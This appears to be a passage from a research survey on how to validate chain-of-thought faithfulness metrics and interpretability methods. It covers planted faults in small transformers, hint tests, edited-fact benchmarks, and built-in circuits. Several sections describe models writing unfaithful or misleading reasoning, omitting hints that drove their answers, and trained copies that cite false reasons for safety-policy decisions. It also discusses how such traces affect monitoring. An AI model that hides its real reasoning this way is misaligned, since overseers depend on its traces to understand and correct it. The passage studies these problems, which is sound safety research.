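Wang and colleagues designed the task to study training, but it could also be used to test faithfulness metrics. A researcher could train a model at 1% prompt noise and 10% reasoning noise, saving one copy during the stepwise phase and another at the end. Both copies have the same architecture and training data, and both can receive the chain 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. The chain is faithful to the early copy's computation but not to the late copy's. A good metric should score the chain higher for the early copy, which it cannot do from the text alone.

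The two copies also differ in accuracy and in length of training, and a metric might respond to one of those differences instead. Repeating the comparison between fully trained models on either side of the noise threshold would help rule this out. Each model takes 50 minutes to train, so a researcher can train dozens of each kind and report how often the metric ranks them correctly. But the labels come from replacing the step, so they are not an independent check on metrics that also replace steps.

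The task leaves out much of what makes real traces difficult. It has no ordinary language, so there is nothing to paraphrase and no professor's hint for a trace to omit. Each trace has only one step, so the task cannot test whether a metric can find the unfaithful step among faithful ones. The answer can come only from the question or the step, whereas a language model may combine a hint, a remembered fact and part of its written argument. The truncation test is also awkward to run, because these models have seen only complete chains and removing the step could confuse a stepwise model and a skip-step model alike.

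### Tracking a state over many steps

Some other synthetic tasks have longer traces. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers on *state tracking*, in which the model reads a list of moves and writes the state after each one. In one version, each move adds a number modulo 60. In a harder version, each move rearranges five objects in one of 60 ways.

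Zhang and colleagues then put errors into the written states. An error in an older state had little effect, because the model computes each new state from the latest one and the next move. An error in the latest state cut accuracy on the next state to 0.017, about chance for 60 states. This drop is consistent with the model relying on the written state but does not prove it, because a model that was merely confused by the error would also score badly. The arithmetic task makes it possible to distinguish the two cases, because one can calculate which wrong answer a stepwise model should give.

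When Zhang and colleagues included such errors in the training data, accuracy after an error in the latest state rose to 0.896. Although the text showed a false state, the model's activations still contained the true one, which the model appeared to recover from the position where it had first computed it. When they blocked the last layer from attending to that position, a *probe* (a simple classifier trained to read information from activations) could no longer identify the correct next state from that layer's activations. The same change made little difference to a model trained without the errors.

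Zhang and colleagues present this as robustness. It does protect accuracy, but it makes the written reasoning less faithful, because the model now carries its reasoning forward in activations that the reader cannot see. Noisy steps in the training data had a similar effect here and in the arithmetic task, which suggests that this way of planting a fault works for more than one kind of problem.

Randomly deleting intermediate states from the training data also produced models whose traces leave steps out. These models held the next state and the two after it in their activations at once. Blocking the skipped state made the following one disappear too, so the model was still computing the step it had learned not to write. This method plants an omission where the missing step is known, which is harder to do by editing a trace.

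A cruder test replaces the whole trace with filler or random symbols. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports doing this with small transformers on similar problems. As with the filler test on larger models, high accuracy shows only that the model can solve the problems without the trace, which is not enough to label the model as skip-step.

### Longer training and uneven reliance

In the arithmetic task, long training could make a model less faithful. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, found that models were unfaithful early in training and became more faithful later. They trained 12-layer transformers to compare or sort invented people by attributes such as height, after writing a trace that listed each person's value. They measured an "unfaithfulness gap", the accuracy of the final answers minus the accuracy when both the trace and the answer had to be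 right. The gap opened early because models learned to answer before they could write the trace reliably, and it closed with further training.

The difference probably comes from the training data. The traces of Pengmei and colleagues were always correct, so using them did not make a model less accurate, whereas the arithmetic model that switched to skip-step reasoning was trained on steps with many errors. The gap is also a looser measure than replacing a step, since it compares only what the model writes. It is even looser for sorting, where some of the gap comes from partly correct orders, which earn partial credit as answers but count as failures once the trace is included.

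A single trace can also contain both steps that the model uses and steps that it ignores, and a metric that gives the whole trace one score can't distinguish them. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to do long multiplication digit by digit, then changed single numbers in its working. When they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4 in 8,493 × 7, the model wrote 59,471 instead of 59,451, the error expected if it was using the carry. When they changed a carry from 0 to 9 in 7,967 × 1,000, the next digit in the working changed but the product did not, apparently because the model copies a number when multiplying it by 1. Shortcuts like this were the most common reason that a change failed to have its predicted effect.

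### Mazes with traces from the wrong problem

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, created a more extreme fault in much longer traces. They trained models with about 380 million parameters to find routes through 30-by-30 mazes. Before giving a route, the model writes out a search in the style of the standard route-finding algorithm A*, listing the squares it considers and their estimated costs. A program can check every operation in this trace.

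For some models, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the training traces so that each maze came with the search of a different maze. On new mazes of the type used in training, the results were:

| Training data | Correct routes | Correct routes with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Routes only | 10.0% | No trace |
| Routes with the right traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Routes with shuffled traces | 83.3% | 0% |

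The models trained on shuffled traces clearly benefited from writing them, even though the traces were worthless as descriptions of a search through the given maze. Such traces would be a demanding test for faithfulness metrics, because a metric that deletes the trace and measures the drop in accuracy might well show that the trace matters and wrongly classify it as faithful.

A valid trace may still play no part in finding the route, so validity does not establish faithfulness. Validity can also change independently of accuracy. Valmeekam and colleagues took models trained with the right traces on another type of maze and added reinforcement learning that rewarded correct routes. The share of correct routes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of those routes with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

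In a separate experiment on length, 87.9% of correct routes came with valid traces on mazes like those in training, but only 51.8% did on the hardest mazes, where the A* trace is 4,000 to 4,500 tokens (roughly, symbols) long. Part of this drop is expected, because one bad operation invalidates the whole trace and a longer trace has more chances to contain one.

A synthetic task gives this much control only when the researcher also trains the model on it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested existing language models on a bracket-matching task. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, probes recovered bracket nesting depth with 82.0% accuracy, but the model solved none of the problems when it wrote out its reasoning. The task's exact rules and checkable steps are not enough to determine what computation Gemma used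 instead.

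## Planting faults in language models with hints and edited facts

A researcher can train a small arithmetic model to use or ignore its written steps, but training a full-sized language model from scratch to do the same is impractical. It is easier to plant one known cause of an existing model's answer, either as a hint in the prompt or as an edited fact. A good metric should then distinguish a reasoning trace that reflects this cause from one that does not.

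### How often a hint changes the answer

A hint is only useful as a planted cause if it changes the answer, and it often does not. In their study of the hint test, Zaman and Srivastava gave three small models 2,376 school science questions, each with a hint towards an option the model had not chosen. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer field in the question's metadata, or black squares marking an option. The models switched to the hinted option at very different rates:

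| Model | Professor | Metadata | Black squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 60% | 96% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 7% | 7% | 4% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 15% | 47% | 3% |

When 96% of answers switch to the hinted option, the hint is almost certainly the cause. When only 3% switch, that inference is much weaker, because any edit to a prompt can change an uncertain answer. Comparing switches to the hinted option with switches to the other wrong options would show how many switches the hint caused.

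The models in this experiment always wrote the most probable next token. This removes random variation, but it tests only one of the many traces a model might write in ordinary use. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run is not definitive evidence of faithfulness, because the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input.

Checking whether the trace mentions the hint is also difficult because some traces are empty. The metadata hint changed 1,125 of Llama 3's answers to the science questions, and the test classed 1,123 of the traces as unfaithful. Of these, 1,014 were empty or contained only end-of-text markers. An empty trace omits the hint without giving a false account of the model's reasoning.

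A language model judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint, and its verdicts on single traces were poor. It agreed with Zaman and Srivastava's labels on 80 of 100 traces, but only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. These figures imply that 16 traces acknowledged the hint, and that the judge found 5 of them and wrongly reported acknowledgements in 9 others. A judge that always answered no would have agreed with the labels on 84 traces.

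The judge classed 86 traces as unfaithful and the human labels give 84, so the judge's errors nearly cancel out in the total. The high overall rate of unmentioned hints is therefore fairly reliable, but the label on any one trace is not. Validating a metric requires reliable labels for individual traces. Zaman and Srivastava partly addressed this by repeating their comparisons with other metrics on traces that contained no words from the hint, and the trends held.

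### Hints that act through the trace

Even when a trace clearly omits the hint, it may be part of how the hint changed the answer. The professor's opinion might lead the model to write an argument for B, and the argument might then lead it to answer B. Zaman and Srivastava used *causal mediation analysis* to separate this indirect route from a direct one. They took the trace that the model wrote without the hint (the original trace) and the one it wrote with the hint (the hinted trace), and combined them with prompts that did or did not contain the hint:

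direct effect = P(B | hint, original trace) − P(B | no hint, original trace)

indirect effect = P(B | no hint, hinted trace) − P(B | no hint, original trace)

Suppose B has a probability of 0.10 with the original trace and no hint. If adding only the hint raises it to 0.35, the direct effect is 0.25. If swapping in only the hinted trace raises it from 0.10 to 0.50, the indirect effect is 0.40. Zaman and Srivastava averaged both effects over many questions, using hinted traces that did not mention the hint.

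With the professor hint, the indirect effect was statistically significant for every model and dataset. It was larger than the direct effect for Llama 3 on two datasets and smaller for Gemma on two. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata hints, which state the answer outright, and the indirect effect was generally larger for black squares. The hinted traces also made the other options less likely. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that these traces were not purely rationalisations written after the model had settled on its answer.

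That conclusion is reasonable, but a trace can easily pass this test. A trace written under the hint will usually support B and may state it as the answer. Garcia found in experiments with corrupted solutions that small models tend to follow a stated answer regardless of the steps before it.

A trace can also cause the answer while omitting where its argument came from. If the professor's opinion made the model look for reasons to choose B, the trace may give those reasons accurately but leave out why the model looked for them. Whether such a trace is faithful depends on whether faithfulness requires explaining only how the reasons led to the answer, or also how the model came to them.

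This ambiguity limits what hints can show about other metrics. The hint test fails a trace that does not mention the professor, but the filler test passes it if the answer changes when dots replace the trace. Of the Llama 3.2 traces that failed the hint test with the professor hint, 18% to 39% passed the filler test, depending on the dataset. Both results may be correct, because the hint test checks whether the trace mentions the hint, while the filler test checks whether the model needed the trace. An unmentioned hint therefore does not show that the filler test was wrong.

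Zaman and Srivastava also attribute omissions to limited space, since at least one of 16 traces from Gemma acknowledged the professor nearly 90% of the time. But sampling more traces raises that chance whenever a single trace has any probability of acknowledging the hint. Gemma acknowledged the professor in 17% of its single traces on the science questions, and 16 independent traces at that rate would include an acknowledgement 95% of the time. A model that concealed the hint five times out of six would show much the same rise, so the rise is poor evidence that the traces are only incomplete.

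They found more direct signs of the hint inside the models using the *logit lens*, which translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they make most likely. In traces where the model never mentioned the hint, words such as "Stanford" and "professor" appeared near the word "answer", after contrasts such as "however", and at the start of numbered steps. This suggests that the hint was still active while the model organised its argument, although the method cannot show that these activations affected the answer.

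### When models ignore the hint

Newer models often ignore such hints, which leaves the researcher with no planted cause. In an online summary of their simulatability study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 began to reliably ignore hints and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* explains that the company's best earlier tests relied on subtle misbehaviour that it no longer regularly saw in recent models, so the test results were no longer meaningful. Mayne and colleagues call this the *vanishing signal problem* and expect it to affect any metric that depends on misleading a model or catching its reasoning errors.

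The hint test can assess faithfulness only when a hint changes the model's answer, so a model that ignores hints could still have unfaithful traces. Anthropic still expected Sonnet 4.5 to be reasonably faithful, partly because a review of transcripts from late in training found no reasoning that was clearly misleading about what the model did next. The review is useful evidence about monitoring, but it would miss an unfaithful trace that fits the model's behaviour.

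METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* shows how much work it can take to make hints effective again. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many hints more than 85% of the time. Studying only the remaining cases could bias the result, because the model might be more likely to use hints that don't require it to write anything down. METR therefore wrote a prompt, which it calls rather unnatural, to make models use the hints. It then kept only hints that Claude models used at least 95% of the time, or 60% to 70% for Qwen models.

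METR used difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and kept only those that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts without a clue. If the model then gave the right answer with a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue. This is much better evidence of the clue's effect than a changed answer to a multiple-choice question.

METR also varied how much work the clues required. Some stated the answer, while others required a calculation, such as an email saying that the answer was four more than the solution to a riddle. A strict test requires the trace to acknowledge the clue, while a relaxed test requires only that it show every major step. Given the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", a hypothetical trace that works out 16 and then 23 but attributes the numbers to a dream would pass only the relaxed test. Models often failed the strict test even on complex clues. But in 21,272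 traces for clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed test.

Complex clues make good planted causes because the researcher knows which calculations a faithful trace should contain. But models nearly always wrote those calculations down, so complex clues provide many controls and very few faults, at least by the relaxed standard. Models left out simple clues more often, but they may not have needed to write anything about them.

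METR also gave a language model the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and had it decide whether the answer had come from a clue. This detector recognised 99.3% of the clue-based answers and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the answers reached without a clue. Some of this accuracy may come from differences in problem difficulty, because the model that wrote the traces could sometimes solve the problems it answered unaided but could not solve the ones it answered with a clue. Even so, the result is strong evidence that a trace can be useful to a monitor even when it does not acknowledge the clue.

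### Two edited models with the same answer

The label on a hinted trace is uncertain partly because the model writes the trace after reading the hint. *Causal Diagnosticity*, Zaman and Srivastava's benchmark for faithfulness metrics, avoids this problem by choosing two explanations in advance and editing the model. As in the Rihanna example, two edited copies of the model give the same answer for different reasons, so each copy's explanation should be unfaithful to the other.

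The benchmark gives a metric both explanations for the same copy and checks which one scores higher. Its overall score, D, is

D = (pairs where the faithful explanation scores higher + 0.5 × ties) / all pairs.

If a metric scores the faithful explanation higher than the unfaithful one in 60 of 100 pairs, equal in 20 and lower in 20, D is 0.70. A metric that assigns random scores should get about 0.5, and one that gives every explanation the same score gets exactly 0.5.

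There are four tasks:

| Task | Example question | Explanation for one copy | Explanation for the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Is Rihanna a singer? | She is a researcher | She is a lawyer |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece like Paris is to which country? | Both cities are capitals | Each is a city in its country |
| Object counting | How many of apple, dog and grape are fruit? | Apple and grape | Dog and grape |
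| Multi-hop reasoning | Does Baldwin have more children than Eastwood? | Baldwin has 4 and Eastwood has 7 | Baldwin has 3 and Eastwood has 7 |

In the analogy task, one copy of the model is edited to make Lyon the capital of France. It can still complete the analogy because Paris remains a French city. Both copies keep that fact, so the explanation about cities may be faithful to either. The explanation about capitals is clearly unfaithful only to the copy with the altered capital, so the comparison has to use that copy. The multi-hop task is the most complex, and its paired explanations can differ by as little as one number.

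Zaman and Srivastava tested two models, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion). Their main method, *in-context editing*, puts the new fact in the prompt and asks the model to use it, without changing the weights. They also tried *MEMIT*, which changes the weights in layers that store factual knowledge. MEMIT accepts only facts in a rigid format, so they could not use it for the multi-hop task.

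They generated most of the explanations themselves, with help from GPT-4o on the multi-hop task, because a model's own explanation might not mention the edited fact. This makes the labels clearer, but the main results do not test metrics on the models' own explanations.

The benchmark can only test metrics that accept a supplied explanation and score each case separately. This excludes the hint test, which requires the model to write a new explanation after the input changes, because the new explanation would no longer belong to the original pair.

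### Results by metric and task

For the benchmark, Zaman and Srivastava turned the four tests by Lanham and colleagues into continuous scores. For truncation, filler tokens and added mistakes, the score is how much the probability of the model's answer falls when the explanation is damaged. In one example, they told the model that the baseball player Satchel Paige plays hurling and asked whether he plays baseball. With the explanation that he plays hurling, the model gave "no" a probability of 0.96. When they cut the explanation to "Satchel Paige profess", the probability fell to 0.05, which gives a score of 0.91. The paraphrasing score is one minus the fall, because rewording a faithful explanation should not change the answer.

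The published values of D are below, with Qwen first and Gemma second:

| Metric | Fact-checking | Multi-hop | Object counting | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.828, 0.893 | 0.682, 0.585 | 0.630, 0.843 | 0.561, 0.810 |
| Truncation | 0.756, 0.838 | 0.468, 0.435 | 0.566, 0.724 | 0.534, 0.859 |
| Added mistakes | 0.534, 0.427 | 0.542, 0.402 | 0.614, 0.579 | 0.590, 0.639 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556, 0.525 | 0.448, 0.525 | 0.425, 0.385 | 0.535, 0.430 |
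| CC-SHAP, explanation before answer | 0.559, 0.598 | 0.442, 0.488 | 0.539, 0.506 | 0.318, 0.939 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after answer | 0.554, 0.540 | 0.438, 0.658 | 0.551, 0.466 | 0.345, 0.898 |
| Simulatability | 0.501, 0.507 | 0.502, 0.512 | 0.499, 0.500 | 0.501, 0.501 |

The filler tokens metric did best overall and was the only one significantly above chance on every task with both models. Truncation did well on fact-checking but fell below 0.5 on the multi-hop task. Simulatability was close to 0.5 throughout. Zaman and Srivastava consider the analogy results unreliable because their check suggested that in-context edits to well-known capitals often failed.

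The original filler test replaces each character of the explanation with three dots. Replacing the whole explanation with just three dots raised D to 0.948 and 0.928 on fact-checking and to 0.742 and 0.765 on the multi-hop task.

Continuous scores usually did better than yes-or-no verdicts, which often tie. With Qwen, switching to the continuous version raised the filler-token test's score from 0.500 to 0.828 on fact-checking and from 0.495 to 0.682 on the multi-hop task. The truncation test's score rose from 0.496 to 0.756 on fact-checking, but the paraphrasing test did worse on three of the four tasks. These results weaken one part of the case against the hint test, because Zaman and Srivastava reassessed the traces that had failed the hint test with a yes-or-no filler test, and the yes-or-no version scored between 0.444 and 0.500 in the benchmark.

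The benchmark's results depend heavily on details of the procedure. In an earlier version of the paper, Zaman and Srivastava reported a D of 0.280 for filler tokens on fact-checking with Gemma, compared with 0.893 in the published version. The earlier table appears to give no credit for ties, but this cannot explain the whole difference, because half credit would have raised D only to 0.640 even if all the remaining pairs had been ties.

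The lead of filler tokens also depended on the main set-up. With Qwen, D changed as follows:

| Set-up | Fact-checking | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context edits, prepared explanations | 0.828 | 0.630 | 0.682 |
| Weight edits with MEMIT | 0.498 | 0.496 | Not tested |
| Explanations written by the model | 0.485 | 0.528 | 0.507 |
| Instruction-tuned version of the model | 0.578 | 0.663 | 0.640 |

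The MEMIT result on fact-checking is weak evidence about the filler-tokens metric, because many of those edits failed. On object counting, however, the MEMIT edits worked better than the in-context edits, and the metric still fell to chance. Zaman and Srivastava found no significant difference between the editing methods outside fact-checking and concluded that the choice of method has little effect on the overall results. That overall finding does little to show that the choice is unimportant for filler tokens in particular.

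The results for explanations written by the model are also troubling. Zaman and Srivastava found that these explanations often left out the edit in the analogy and object-counting tasks, so those pairs may not have differed in faithfulness. They do not report this problem for fact-checking, where the filler-tokens metric's score fell from 0.828 to 0.485. Paraphrasing, one of the weaker metrics in the main results, did best overall on the model's own explanations, scoring 0.596 on fact-checking and 0.670 on the multi-hop task.

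Scores showed no clear trend with model size. With instruction-tuned Qwen models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, filler tokens scored 0.663, 0.942 and 0.903 on object counting but 0.578, 0.692 and 0.538 on fact-checking.

### Faithfulness or agreement with the edited fact

A high D may only show that a metric prefers explanations that agree with the edited fact. The filler test makes this clear because its score is

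P(answer | explanation) − P(answer | dots).

If both explanations in a pair lead to the same answer, replacing each with the same three dots makes the second term identical for both. The term then cancels out, so the metric gives the better score to the explanation that makes the model more confident. Consistent with this, replacing the dots with stars, dashes, dollar signs or paragraph marks left D unchanged at 0.948 on fact-checking with Qwen.

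If the prompt says that Rihanna is a researcher, an explanation that calls her a lawyer contradicts it, which may make the model less confident. A metric could detect this effect without measuring how the model reached its answer. The same effect could explain some of the low scores for paraphrasing, whose formula reverses the sign. On object counting with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, filler tokens scored 0.942 and paraphrasing scored 0.117.

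Zaman and Srivastava's check on the edits supports the same conclusion. On fact-checking, the models assigned a higher probability to the matching explanation than to the conflicting one in nearly every pair. A metric that ranked explanations only by the probability the model assigned to their text would therefore score close to 1, higher than any metric in the main results. Yet many unfaithful traces are also highly probable, since models write them without being asked to.

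The benchmark is right to treat the explanation that agrees with the edited fact as the more faithful of the two, if the model really used that fact. But an ordinary unfaithful trace may agree with everything the model has learned. For example, a model might recall the perimeter of a triangle and then write a correct derivation without using it to get the answer. The derivation doesn't contradict anything the model has learned, so a metric that relies on such contradictions would miss the fault.

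An in-context edit also closely resembles a hint, since both are statements in the prompt meant to influence the answer. The explanation that Rihanna is a researcher does not mention that the prompt supplied this fact, so it is unfaithful by the hint test's standard, but Causal Diagnosticity uses it as the faithful explanation in the pair.

To separate faithfulness from agreement with the prompt, a researcher could add two new facts that each support the model's answer. Removing them one at a time would identify cases where only one affects the answer. The researcher could then compare an explanation that cites this fact with one that cites the other. Both explanations would agree with the prompt, but only the first would give the reason the model used.

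## Testing interpretability methods on models with built-in mechanisms

The results on edited facts suggest that a metric that uses only a model's text and answer probabilities may score an explanation highly because it agrees with the prompt. *Interpretability methods* examine the model's weights and activations, so they could in principle show which reason the model used. These methods need checking too. Nobody knows the true mechanism inside an ordinary language model, so researchers test them on models with a mechanism they have built in, either by writing the weights directly or by training the model to follow a known rule.

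### Transformers compiled from code

RASP, a programming language that Weiss and colleagues published in 2021, has operations that match the parts of a transformer. Some correspond to *attention heads*, which move information between positions in the text, and others to *MLP layers*, which process the information at each position. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, compiles a RASP program into weights for a transformer that runs it. For example, a program that marks every "b" right after an "a" might use one attention head to copy the previous letter and an MLP layer to check for the pair.

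When a model is compiled from a known program, the program serves as an answer key for interpretability methods. A good method should identify the heads and layers that carry out the program and report that the other components do not matter. The model's outputs cannot replace the key, because different programs can produce the same outputs. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) describes two compiled programs that perform the same detection task by different rules and agree at all 98 positions tested. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also uses compiled programs, but to study the separate problem of when two mechanisms count as the same.

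Compiled transformers are very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that most of the weights and activations in compiled transformers are zero. Compiled transformers also lack *superposition*, the storage of many features in the same activations, which many researchers expect in trained networks. A method that works on a compiled model may therefore not work on a trained one.

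### Training a known circuit into a transformer

Gupta and colleagues tried to make the weights realistic while keeping the mechanism known. For each of 85 compiled programs, they trained a new transformer to implement the program's *circuit*, the components and connections that perform its computation. They added one circuit that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2, which completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

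Training on correct answers alone would not be enough, because the new transformer might find its own way to produce them. Gupta and colleagues started from *interchange intervention training*, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. Suppose that a program takes a number x, computes 3x in one step and then adds 2. Training works as follows:

1. The researcher pairs the step that computes 3x with one component of the transformer.
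2. The researcher picks two inputs, a base of 1 and a source of 4.
3. The program runs on the base, but with the value of its 3x step taken from the source. That value is 12 instead of 3, so the output is 14 instead of 5.
4. The transformer runs on the base with the same swap in the paired component.
5. Training adjusts the transformer's weights to bring its output closer to 14.

Training repeats this for many pairs of inputs and includes ordinary runs without a swap, where the output for the base should be 5.

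A transformer can pass all these checks and still use components outside the circuit. Suppose it has two more components, one computing x and the other −x, and adds both to the output. They cancel out, so the transformer still gives 5 normally and 14 after the swap. But if the researcher swaps only the component that computes x, the output becomes 3 + 4 − 1 + 2, or 8. Gupta and colleagues' strict version of the training also swaps components that have no partner in the program and penalises any change in the output, which would have to stay at 5 in this example.

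Gupta and colleagues trained their main models until both kinds of swap gave the required output every time on the validation data. Components outside the circuit often affected the answer in models trained without the strict penalty, but had little effect in models trained with it, even when the researchers replaced activations with their average value, which they had not done in training. Some of these components did matter when the researchers replaced activations with zeros. They accept that this may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", although many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. Even in these models, the built-in circuit is an exact ground truth only for the kinds of change that someone has tested.

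### How circuit-discovery methods scored

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these models to compare methods that search for circuits automatically:

- *ACDC* replaces the activations on one connection at a time with those from another input, and drops the connection if the output barely changes.
- *Subnetwork probing* learns which parts of the model it can switch off without harming performance. One version switches off components and another switches off connections.
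- *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, to estimate the effect of replacing each connection.
- *EAP with integrated gradients* improves the estimate by averaging gradients at several points between the two sets of activations.

They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen connection in the circuit above a randomly chosen connection outside it, so a score of 0.5 is chance. ACDC did significantly better than every other method except EAP with integrated gradients. A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen score from component-level subnetwork probing about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, which relied mainly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found little difference between these two methods.

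How the circuits were planted may have affected this ranking. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores on both kinds of swap. Subnetwork probing and plain EAP both depend on gradients. They describe their benchmark as a worst case, and argue that a method that fails on it will not give faithful results on large models. This argument is weak if a method can fail because of a side effect of the planting.

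### From known circuits to larger models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a broader benchmark with public leaderboards. It includes one model with a known circuit, trained in the style of InterpBench, but most of its tests use ordinary language models. For these, the benchmark measures how closely a proposed circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. A distance of 0 is best. The results below all come from the task of completing a sentence with the right name:

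| Method | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 (distance, lower is better) | Qwen 2.5 (distance, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP with integrated gradients, on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, replacing activations with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, replacing activations with those from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Exact replacement of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
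| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Exact replacement was the best method on GPT-2 but did worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, or that testing connections one at a time misses their combined effects. With only one known circuit, small differences in the first column mean little. The table still shows that reproducing a model's behaviour is not the same as finding its actual circuit.

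MIB also tests methods for finding a single variable inside a model, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. If a method has found the carry, replacing it with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The best method produced the expected change in 65% of cases at the best layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Features from *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), which re-express activations as many features with only a few active at once, did no better than single neurons. Llama was not built to use a carry, however, so a low score may mean either that the method failed or that the model adds in some other way.

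*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition using MIB, combining several circuit-discovery methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components with unstable effects.

Researchers have also begun to use language models as agents that explain circuits, and to judge them by whether they reproduce published explanations. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows why this test is unreliable. Its agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, seemed competitive with human experts on six published circuits. However, Claude showed signs of having memorised at least one of the analyses, and could guess others from superficial cues. The published explanations were also not always right. One attention head labelled a "previous-token head" attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time across 150 ordinary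 texts.

Planted circuits avoid much of this. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) extends InterpBench into a test with 84 circuits and 163 labelled components. An agent receives each circuit and has to explain what each component does. The original program supplies the correct explanation.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) reverses Tracr's procedure and often recovers simple programs from small trained transformers. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents wrote transformer weights directly, without training. With Claude Opus 5.5, all 26 runs on 13 algorithmic tasks reached 100% accuracy on new examples. One of these transformers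 finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly replacing the larger number with the difference between the two.

Mehta and colleagues also had an agent describe each model in at most 200 words, then had a fresh session rebuild the model from that description. All the rebuilt algorithmic models were fully accurate, which is good evidence that the descriptions were adequate. Their aim was to build understandable models, mainly of brain activity, but these models could also serve as test cases for interpretability methods. They would probably share the weakness of Tracr's models, since half of the best Opus models had 166 parameters or fewer.

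### What a method adds to asking the model

An interpretability method can find a planted mechanism and still not be useful. If a researcher can learn a model's rule by asking it why it answered yes, a tool that finds the same rule adds nothing. A fair test therefore has to compare the method with asking the model or reading its output, and credit it only for what it adds to them.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark around this rule in *Pando*. They fine-tuned 720 copies of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or violating a safety policy. Each input lists ten fields, such as a car's colour or the level of oversight. For each copy, they drew a random decision tree that uses one to four of these fields. One tree might lead to yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. They kept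 only copies that followed their tree on more than 95% of validation inputs.

The copies fall into three equal groups, according to what the training data contained:

- *No explanation*: only inputs and decisions.
- *Faithful*: the decision followed by a short rationale that names the fields the tree used.
- *Misleading*: the decision followed by a confident rationale that names other fields. A model that decides by oversight and logging might cite the user's authorisation.

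The model writes these rationales after its answer, in the form "yes, because ...", so they are not reasoning traces and cannot have helped to produce the answer. *Pando* therefore cannot show whether a method can detect when a model used its written steps. The label "faithful" is also slightly too strong, because although the rationale matches the rule, the model may have learned one procedure for deciding and another for explaining.

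To test a method, Zhong and colleagues drew ten random inputs and recorded the model's decisions. They gave GPT-5.1 these ten labelled examples, with or without one interpretability tool's output on the same inputs, and asked it to propose a rule. GPT-4.1 then used the rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs, and the method's score is the share it predicted correctly. The asking baseline replaced the tool's output with the text the model wrote after "yes, because" or "no, because".

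They also proved a limit on what internal access can add:

0 ≤ best accuracy with the tool − best accuracy without it ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the *conditional mutual information*, the average amount of information the tool's output adds about the model's decision on a new input, given the ten examples, the rationale and the new input itself. If the output adds nothing, I is 0 and no gain is possible. If I is 0.005 nats (a unit of information), the gain is at most 5 percentage points.

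The limit is informative only when I is small. Complete information about an otherwise unpredictable yes-or-no decision is worth 0.69 nats, which puts the limit at a gain of 59 points, but the gain can't exceed 50 points because guessing already gets at least half of the decisions right. The limit also applies to the best possible predictor, whereas a real one such as GPT-5.1 may fail to use new information, or may benefit from a tool that only repackages what the examples already contain.

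The table gives average accuracy across all scenarios and tree depths:

| Information given with the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's rationale | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
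| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

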